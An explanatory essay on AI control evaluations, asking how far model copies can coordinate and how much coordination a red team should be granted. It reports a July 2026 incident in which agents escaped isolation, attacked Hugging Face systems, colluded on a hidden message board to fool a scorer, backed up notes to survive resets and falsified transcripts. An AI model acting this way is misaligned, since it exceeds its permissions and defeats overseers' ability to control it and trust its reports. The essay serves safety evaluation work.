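The largest study of repeated choices, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), gave 105 models 96 prompts with no single right answer, usually eight times each. All but one of the prompts asked for a one-word example of something, such as a tree or a tool. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers for a tree, and "hammer" 95 per cent of those for a tool. The remaining prompt just asked for a word, and 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity". A preference for common words doesn't by itself explain this, because "serendipity" ranked 113th in everyday frequency among the 122 different words the models gave.

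Those figures pool many different models. Copies of a single model can agree even more closely, sometimes on an answer that other models rarely give. When asked the same question eight times, Claude Fable 5 gave an average of 1.6 different answers. It named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit every time, while most answers from the whole group were cheddar and apple.

But how often copies agree varies between language models. DeepSeek built v3-0324 and the later v3.2 on the same base model, yet v3-0324 gave the same answer in all eight runs for 35 of the 96 prompts, while v3.2 did so for only seven. Parikh attributes the difference to the training after the base model.

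Parikh also compared the stages of training in three families of open models. The biggest change came when developers trained the raw model on example responses. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23 to 54 per cent at this stage, and later stages changed it little. The raw model already favoured the common answer, ranking it above the other popular ones in 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance.

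Reasoning didn't make the answers more varied across the group. Of the 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. People converge too, though less strongly. Parikh compared the models with surveys in which American students listed examples of 20 of the same categories, counting only each student's first example. The top answer accounted for 36 per cent of the students' responses and 69 per cent of the models'. The surveys used a different procedure from the prompts, so the comparison is rough.

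All the copies in these tests saw the same prompt, but deployed copies often see different ones. Smith's *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, an informal test on a personal blog, gives some idea of how much this can matter. Claude Opus 4.5 was asked for a random male name in 100 separate calls and answered "Marcus" every time. Adding a few random English words to the prompt produced many more different names across five Claude models. Adding random characters was less reliable, and Opus 4.5 still answered "Marcus" 111 times out of 111 when each prompt included a new string of 32 characters.

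### Agreement without messages

Suppose training leaves a model with a 90 per cent chance of choosing A and a 10 per cent chance of choosing B. If two copies with the same context choose independently and without communicating, both choose A 81 per cent of the time and both choose B 1 per cent of the time, so they agree on 82 per cent of attempts. The table compares this model with one that chooses A and B with equal probability and with one whose preference is as strong as GPT-4o's was on the marbles.

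| Probability of the favourite answer | Two copies agree | Two copies differ | Ten copies all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 82% | 18% | 34.9% |
| 99.7% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 97.0% |

Whether the copies' choices are independent depends on what the evaluator already knows. If she knows that the model chooses A 90 per cent of the time, watching the first copy tells her nothing new about the second. If she knows only that it chooses one of the two letters 90 per cent of the time, but not which one, she should give the second copy a 50 per cent chance of choosing A, and raise that to 82 per cent after seeing the first copy choose A. The choices are then correlated for her, although the copies' only link is that they run the same weights.

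This also matters for rare acts. An evaluator might think there is a one in ten chance that training has produced a model that misbehaves in one run in 100, and that otherwise the model never misbehaves. Her average estimate would then be one misbehaving run in 1,000. If she treated 1,000 copies as independent at that rate, she would calculate a 63 per cent chance that at least one misbehaves. The correct figure is 10 per cent, but if any copy misbehaves, about ten probably will.

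The stateless assumption already allows copies to agree, since the red team can send "always choose A" to every copy. But it may overestimate real copies when the best instruction requires them to choose at random. In the two-letter game, the safety score was 75 per cent when each copy flipped its own fair coin and the overseer had learned the team's habits. If the copies could not avoid choosing A 90 per cent of the time, the overseer would guess A and the copies would win only 1 per cent of the time, giving a safety score of 99 per cent.

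Real copies may also have an advantage that the stateless assumption leaves out. If they all read the same news story, some detail in it could push them all towards the same choice, acting as a shared random signal that nobody had set up. Because the copies have the same weights, they would tend to react to the detail in the same way without first agreeing on what it meant. The overseers could predict that reaction by giving the story to another copy, provided they knew which story to use and the copy behaved normally during the test.

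A single planner knows what every copy has done. Sharing a bias in their random choices or reading the same news story doesn't give copies that knowledge. A study by the UK's AI Security Institute found that the overseer did markedly worse when agents had a common planner.

### Coordination games

Copies might also coordinate by reasoning about one another. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 models. Copies of each model played single rounds of various games without messages, and were told only that the other players were running the same model. A score of 0 meant that the copies did as well as players in a standard equilibrium without a shared signal, 1 meant the best joint result and −1 the worst. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly all the two-player games. Many of the 11 open models did well when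 the copies had to make the same choice. Several open models scored below −0.5 when the copies had to choose differently, because both copies tended to choose the same option.

GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that required different choices. With two options, copies in identical contexts can differ on at most half of their attempts, so the two prompts probably weren't identical. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player number to tell them apart, but they also describe querying them as Player 1 and Player 2. Those labels would let the copies settle on different choices, like ticket numbers in the permit office. The scores also come from the probabilities each copy stated, not from its actual choices. A copy that said it would choose each option half of the time got credit for doing so, even though the coin experiments give good reason to doubt that it would.

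The researchers also tested the open models in games between teams of two or three copies. When there were three actions to choose from, most models scored below 0 in nearly every kind of game. The researchers left the two commercial models out of these games because of the cost, so the results don't show how well frontier models coordinate in groups.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people who had answered the same questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each player chose from a short list and was told either to pick any option, to guess what a partner would pick, or to try to match the partner. The models agreed with one another more than people did when told only to pick. When told to match, they were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham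 ones. Much of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from shared habits rather than an effort to coordinate.

Models from the same family chose the same answer more often than models in a mixed group. More reasoning didn't help them match. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then took the first option on the list, although the researchers had shuffled the lists. If copies saw the options in different orders, this habit would make them choose different answers.

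### Ability and inclination

In all of these experiments, the researchers told the models what to do. A model that can keep to a low rate when asked might never do so on its own, and a model that answers "heads" ten times may not have been trying to be random. In the coordination games, the researchers also told the copies who their partners were. A deployed instance may not know that other copies are running, or how many there are, and without that number it can't work out what rate to choose.

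Control evaluations are more concerned with what a model can do than with what it is inclined to do, and poor results are weaker evidence about ability than good ones. If a model keeps to a rate of 1 in 1,000 when asked, it clearly can, at least under those conditions. If it fails, the cause may be a bad prompt, or the model may have hidden its ability. To forbid the red team from using precise low rates, evaluators would need evidence that the model still fails after a serious attempt to train it to succeed.

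The default answers in Parikh's census are closer to unprompted behaviour, since nobody told the models to agree. But a model has nothing to gain by naming one tree over another, so its preference for oak doesn't show how it would behave if it had a goal of its own.

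## Observation: whether deployed instances stay separate

The calculations for stateless copies apply to a real deployment only if the copies can't pass information to one another. By default they can't, but companies often add memory or links between instances because these make the model more useful.

### Ordinary links between instances

A memory feature saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the context of later ones. It normally covers a single user's conversations, so instances serving the same user can build on each other's work but stay separate from other users' instances. A code repository can link many more instances. When a coding agent (a model that works through a task in steps, using software tools) changes a shared project, agents that open the project later can read the change and any comments left with it. A task tracker lets an agent see which jobs the others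 have taken or finished, so it could follow the instruction "unless somebody has already done this", which was useless in the permit office.

Some agents also start other agents. OpenAI trains its frontier models to use a collaboration tool that lets one agent start a few others, divide a task among them and exchange information. Anthropic sorts sessions of its coding tool, Claude Code, into nine kinds of work, one of which is directing other agents or automated processes.

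Even if the new agents never report back, the first agent can assign each of them a different part of the work, whereas identical copies choosing independently can't divide roles this way. If the new agents report back, the first agent can act as the communication device from the theory of teams, and the group becomes a single planner.

Companies have good reason to link agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem and shared their findings through a common forum. In 800 hours of combined work, they closed 97 per cent of the performance gap that the task measured, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers in a week.

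The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. That count doesn't show how many of them could see one another's work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic checks every action before an agent carries it out. The company says it designed its monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, so it doesn't assume that checking agents one at a time is enough.

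With this many agents, at least one is likely to try to make contact, even if each rarely does. If each of 30,000 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving a message where others could find it, at least one would do so about 95 per cent of the time.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI made contact with each other, although the company had intended to keep them apart. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

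*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and had meant to isolate them from one another. But about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released publicly. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

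The agents that looked for help usually had a task they couldn't solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join. A control evaluation made up of short, solvable tasks could easily have shown the agents staying separate.

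Once in contact, many agents worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and far more time left. The second agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

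Although each agent had its own task to pass, many acted like members of a team with a shared payoff. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others, though often they had little chance left of passing.

The agents still fell short of a single planner, which never has to wait for a reply or check who sent a message. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. Others overwrote one another's work.

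The agents don't seem to have had a joint plan before they met. Several were surprised to find the board, and one wrote, "We've found other agents!" But they shared their training. When OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs, it found rare cases of agents learning to use improvised channels even with the official collaboration tool switched off, and the training had reinforced this. OpenAI believes the habit came from training with the official tool, where working with other agents helps. Training can therefore pass a habit from earlier runs to later instances that have no memory of those runs.

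In some of these cases, an agent wrote a note as a memory aid for itself, and other agents later came across it. A note written to make up for one instance's lack of memory also works as a message to any other instance that can read it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents immediately understand very terse messages, perhaps because the agents were running the same or similar models. Such models also tend to make the same choices without exchanging messages.

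Removing one channel separated the agents only briefly. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced a shared service that agents had been using to leave messages, which erased everything they had written there. It restarted the tests the next day, and agents were in contact again within about a day.

### What one incident can show

The incident shows that an evaluator can't assume instances are separate just because a company intended them to be, but not how often separation fails. Most of the 1,200 agents joined a board that already existed, so the 1,200 can't be counted as independent failures.

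OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. It later tested how often models attacked systems outside their task, and found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. Those tests measured attacks on infrastructure, but agents might still contact one another without attacking anything.

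Researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026. Such boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. The July case was therefore not the only one, but these reports don't show how often this happens, and the investigation's terms excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

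The evidence about how well the agents coordinated is also weaker than the evidence for how many agents and messages there were. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and only six days at OpenAI, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. They warn that these readers made mistakes, may have exaggerated the coordination, and could have deliberately misled them. The participating agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Since the participants hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, it's hard to tell how much working together helped them.

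Even without a known failure rate, an evaluator can calculate how much a failure would matter. Suppose that separation fails with probability f, that the copies can tell when it has failed, and that they can then coordinate as well as a single planner. The safety score is then

(1 − f) × the stateless score + f × the single-planner score.

The earlier task required one act in five identical runs and another act in the next five. If separation fails 1 per cent of the time, the chance of harm on that task rises from about 0.1 to about 1.1 per cent, and nearly all of that risk comes from the failures. In the example of 1,000 copies where one catch undid everything, the same failure rate raises the chance of harm only from 23.9 to 24.1 per cent. The more the stateless score improves on the single-planner score, the more it depends on evidence that the copies are separate. A hostile model would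 also have a reason to make separation fail as often as it could.

### Proving that an instance has forgotten

A company could try to supply that evidence by proving that its instances forget. *Conditional Recall* examines what players can gain from such a proof, using an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories. In one example, a buyer won't pay for a secret without seeing it, but has no reason to pay once he has seen it. If he can take the pill whenever he decides not to buy, the seller can safely show him the secret. The pill works because the seller sees him take it and he can't get the memory back later.

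For AI agents, *Conditional Recall* proposes trusted execution environments, in which a computer's hardware stops outsiders, including the machine's operator, from reading or altering a running program and its data. The hardware can also prove cryptographically which program is running. If that program deletes its data when it finishes, other people can verify this without trusting the operator. Running a language model this way on recent Nvidia chips slows it by at most 7 per cent. Researchers have still extracted secrets from such environments by measuring timing or observing which parts of memory a program uses.

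Oversight would need different guarantees from the trade described in *Conditional Recall*. The buyer in that trade takes an amnesia pill in exchange for a look at the secret, but a hostile model would benefit from remembering, so the company would have to impose the forgetting. *Conditional Recall* also suggests that instances could check one another's reasoning for leaks. A control evaluation can't rely on this if the checkers are copies of the model under test, because it assumes those copies are hostile too.

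Proof that an instance has deleted its own data also isn't enough if the instance can leave notes elsewhere. During the July incident, some agents were reset to an earlier state, and Wijk and colleagues report that agents apparently began backing up their notes on the message board so the notes would survive. The company would therefore have to guarantee that nothing one instance writes can reach another, including work that users requested. It can't guarantee this for agents that write code for the same project, because each has to read what the others wrote.

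Overseers need a record of what the instances did, even if the instances don't remember it. Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the incident only because OpenAI had kept the agents' transcripts. A sealed environment that deleted everything would have left them very little to read. The company would have to keep records that its overseers can read but the instances can't. That is difficult if the overseers use the same model to read them, as the investigators did with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the instances doing the reading then learn what the other instances did. Wijk and colleagues worried that reading the transcripts might have made their analysis agents more likely to think of colluding.

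## Practice: how much an evaluator should concede to the adversary

A company can rarely prove that its instances are separate, so evaluators usually have to set the red team's powers without knowing how well the real instances could coordinate. The company may deploy a dangerous system if they make the red team too weak, or give up a useful one if they make it too strong.

### The case for a single planner

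A single planner can do anything separate copies can, so the single-planner score is a lower bound on safety. If that score is 90 per cent, actual safety should be at least 90 per cent, whatever the copies can share.

This holds only if the red team searches well. Suppose the best joint plan it finds succeeds 10 per cent of the time, but it has overlooked a simple rule with which stateless copies would succeed 15 per cent of the time. The reported 90 per cent is then too high even for stateless copies. Evaluators can partly guard against this by having the red team look for good stateless rules too, since a rule that beats the joint plan shows that the red team missed a better joint plan.

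The single-planner score also remains valid if the instances stop being isolated. When OpenAI's agents found one another in July 2026, any score that assumed they were isolated would have become invalid.

Finally, evaluators who assume a single planner don't need to work out what copies can do. Under the stateless assumption, they have to check everything the copies can see or share, and any software update could change the result. In the example of 1,000 copies where one catch undoes everything, the score was 50 per cent for a planner and 76 per cent for independent copies. If an update put a serial number in each copy's context, the red team could write "only number 1 acts", and the score for independent copies would fall to 50 per cent even though they exchanged no messages.

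### The case for stateless instances

If the copies really are separate, the single-planner assumption makes a company pay for protection it doesn't need. In the same example, a planner acts once, so the safety score equals the overseer's chance of catching that act. Stateless copies can only choose an average number of acts, λ. If the overseer catches each act with probability c, the copies succeed when at least one acts and the overseer catches none:

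probability of success ≈ e^(−cλ) − e^(−λ).

With c = 1/2, this peaks at 25 per cent when λ is about 1.39. Letting the red team choose its rate therefore lowers the stateless score only from 76 to 75 per cent.

Suppose the company catches bad acts by auditing runs at random, and an audit never misses one. To reach a safety score of 75 per cent, it has to audit about 750 of the 1,000 runs under the single-planner assumption but only about 500 under the stateless one. If it could do only 600 audits, the single-planner test would lead it to shelve a system that met its standard. If separation failed, though, the extra 250 audits would be useful, because the score with 500 audits would drop to 50 per cent.

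Assuming too strong an adversary can also lead a company to choose the wrong safeguards. Suppose protocol A prevents harm 80 per cent of the time against a single planner and 85 per cent against stateless copies, while protocol B prevents it 70 and 97 per cent of the time. An evaluator who looks only at the single-planner results will prefer A. But if the copies are separate, harm occurs 15 per cent of the time under A and 3 per cent under B. If separation sometimes fails, and the copies then do as well as a planner, B is still safer unless separation fails more than about 55 per cent of the time.

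The single-planner score would also be the same whether a company sealed every instance off or gave them all a shared notebook. A company judged only on this score has no reason to pay for isolation, and it could link its instances for convenience without lowering its score.

A supporter of the single-planner assumption could answer that isolation between copies should count as part of the protocol. The red team would start with separate copies and could coordinate them only after finding a way to connect them in the test environment. This approach would reward a company for strong barriers, but a short test might miss a weakness that appears in longer use, as the July incident suggests.

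### A score for each assumption

Evaluators can also report a score under each assumption. The table does this for three earlier examples, with the red team using its best strategy in each. In the first two, the overseer catches each act with probability 1/2. The third is the two-letter game, with overseers who have learned the copies' habits.

| Harm | Single planner | Shared random signal | Stateless instances |
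|---|---|---|---|
| One act among 1,000 copies, which a single catch undoes | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| One act among 1,000 copies, which nobody can undo | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two matching letters that differ from the overseer's guess | 50% | 50% | 75% |

The company can use the gaps to decide which kind of separation is worth implementing. In the first example, the planner does better because it can pick out one copy, so the company should keep serial numbers out of the copies' contexts but needn't worry about a clock they can all see. In the second, isolation doesn't help, because stateless copies can all act, and the first act gets through half the time. In the third, blocking messages isn't enough if the copies share a random signal that the overseers can't see.

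Having two scores can also help evaluators resolve a dispute about which assumption to make, because they can look for evidence of how likely separation is to fail. Suppose the company requires a score of at least 70 per cent for the first harm, and the system scores 50 per cent on the single-planner test and 75 per cent on the stateless one. Weighting the two scores by the probability f that separation fails gives 75 − 25f per cent, so the system meets the standard if f is at most 20 per cent.

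Reporting several scores takes more work, because the red team has to search for the best strategy under each assumption. A company might also advertise only the highest score. Evaluators can reduce both problems by testing against a single planner first. If the system passes, they may not need the other tests. If it fails, they can publish any higher score alongside the single-planner score and the evidence that the instances are separate.

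### Insiders at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators face a similar choice when they decide whether a plant must defend against one disloyal employee or several working together. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the attackers that plants must be ready for in a rule called the design basis threat. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, plants must defend against these attackers "with high assurance", and NRC regulations have included design basis threats since 1979.

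The rule covers sabotage at power reactors and at Category I fuel facilities, which handle large amounts of material that could be used in weapons. It covers theft only at the fuel facilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2005) sets out the wording then in force beside a proposed replacement. Under the old wording, the internal threat for sabotage was "an insider", who could be an employee in any position. For theft, it was either an individual or "a conspiracy between individuals in any position". The conspirators might have detailed knowledge of the facility, or items such as small tools, substitute material and false documents.

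A reactor therefore had to prepare for a lone insider, while a fuel facility also had to prepare for insiders working together. The list of items suggests this may be because a thief has to get the material out and hide that it is missing, which may take several people, whereas one person might be able to damage a reactor. An evaluator could similarly treat harms that need several coordinated acts differently from harms that need only one.

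The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replaced both clauses with "An internal threat" because it wanted flexibility in defining the threat without publishing details that might help an attacker. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* still had this wording in July 2026 and did not mention conspiracy. The commission's final rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2007), also removed the word "individual" from the clause about insiders who help outside attackers, so that the agency could vary their number. The details are in documents that only people with clearance can read, so the public can't tell whether reactors and fuel facilities still face different assumptions about conspiracy. Readers of a safety score would have a similar problem if the evaluators didn't disclose how far the red team could coordinate.

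NRC staff look at tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for, rather than every conceivable attack. To set the number of outside attackers, they analysed hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the few very large ones. The agency also limits the threat to what a private security force can reasonably be expected to face, so it left active defence against air attacks to the military and other federal bodies.

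Within these limits, outside attackers may coordinate as they like, entering as one group, as several groups or as individuals at separate points. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) points out that splitting up isn't always an advantage, and the mock attackers in its force-on-force exercises, the nuclear counterpart of red team tests, can choose whichever approach best exploits a plant's defences. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will stop leading these exercises by 2028 and will instead observe while plants run them. A plant that runs its own test has a reason to go easy on itself. Soto's suggestion that an impartial green team should set the red team's powers would address the same conflict of interest at AI companies.

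The argument that strict assumptions are too burdensome also has a counterpart in nuclear security. In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed looser security rules under a presidential order to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The agency estimated that the changes would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the plan would save owners money by making plants more vulnerable, for example by letting owners rely on local police instead of their own armed responders. The two sides disagree about how much protection is enough, which the savings estimate can't settle.

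The nuclear rule is a precedent for matching the assumed adversary to the potential harm, but AI evaluators can't use it to decide how much coordination to assume. The NRC chose its limits partly for practical reasons and could draw on records of hundreds of attacks, while AI evaluators have very few incidents to learn from.

Human conspiracies also become easier to detect as they grow, because each new recruit might talk or attract attention. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, says that nuclear plants in the 1990s prepared for three attackers and one insider who gave them information but took no part in the assault. It traces this small number to a belief, common in the 1970s, that the authorities would detect any conspiracy of more than a few people. Copies of a model don't face the risk of recruiting, because a control evaluation assumes that every copy is already hostile.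 However, copies need some channel between them, while human conspirators can meet after work.

### Questioning one suspect or two

Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, have worked out how much a questioner gains from questioning its subjects separately. They study interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power asks partly random questions of a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover should nearly always be able to convince the verifier of a true statement, and no prover should have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

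Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, completed the proof that a verifier with one prover can check exactly the problems in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with memory that grows moderately with their size, though it may need an enormous amount of time. The class includes many puzzles about who can force a win in a board game.

In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) added a second prover. They compared the two provers to suspects who prepare a joint alibi before the police question them in separate rooms. The suspects can agree on any story beforehand, but during questioning neither can hear the other's questions or send the other a message.

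In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that this separation lets the verifier check exactly the problems in NEXP. A computer can check a proposed solution to one of these problems in exponential time, but the solution may be exponentially long. For a problem described in 100 symbols, it could have 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, far too many to read. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe it is larger, though nobody has proved this.

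A second suspect helps because the police can use him to check the first one's answers. Suppose they ask the first suspect 100 questions and then put one of them, chosen at random, to the second. If any of the first suspect's answers differs from what the second would say, the police have at least a 1 in 100 chance of finding the mismatch. After 1,000 such rounds, suspects whose stories differ somewhere in every round have at most about a 0.004 per cent chance of escaping. Babai and colleagues note that this kind of argument still works if the provers can talk between rounds, as long as they are apart during each one.

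A lone suspect can adjust each answer to fit the questions so far. With two suspects, this risks a contradiction, because the second hears only one question and doesn't know which others the first has answered. To avoid contradicting the second, the first has to give the same answer to a question whatever came before it. Babai and colleagues call a prover that always answers this way an oracle, and they attribute the increase from PSPACE to NEXP to this restriction. An oracle closely resembles a stateless instance in this respect.

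The result depends on what the provers can share. In Ben-Or and colleagues' model, the provers can plan together and read the same random numbers, so they are closer to copies with a shared random signal than to stateless copies. *Quantum Multi Prover Interactive Proofs with Communicating Provers* (2008) notes that if the provers can also talk during questioning, an ordinary verifier can again check only problems in PSPACE. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) discusses an intermediate case, in which the provers can't send messages but can coordinate their answers in ways that would normally require communication. With two provers and one round of questions and answers, this coordination reduces the class of problems the verifier can check from NEXP to PSPACE.

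More coordination between provers can also help the verifier. Natarajan and Wright (2019), in *NEEXP ⊆ MIP∗*, studied provers that share quantum entanglement, which can correlate their answers without carrying a message. They proved that a verifier can then check at least NEEXP, a class with exponentially larger time limits than NEXP. Entanglement can help dishonest provers cheat, but it can also help honest ones prove true statements. That second effect doesn't carry over to a control evaluation, which has no honest copies.

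These theorems show what a verifier gains if the provers are separated, but they can't show that the provers are separated. Ben-Or and colleagues leave the verifier to ensure that the provers can't communicate. Babai and colleagues note that the timing of messages could also carry information. They rule this out by definition, but say the verifier could instead fix the message schedule in advance. An AI company would have to block such channels in practice.

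It would also have to use the separation, for example by asking two copies the same question and comparing their answers. But two copies can agree on a false answer. Babai and colleagues deal with consistent lies by requiring the answers to be the values of a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at relatively few points, so a few random checks will probably expose a false one. Most work that companies give to language models has no such mathematical pattern. If both copies follow the rule "approve every flawed program", questioning them separately will reveal no contradiction.
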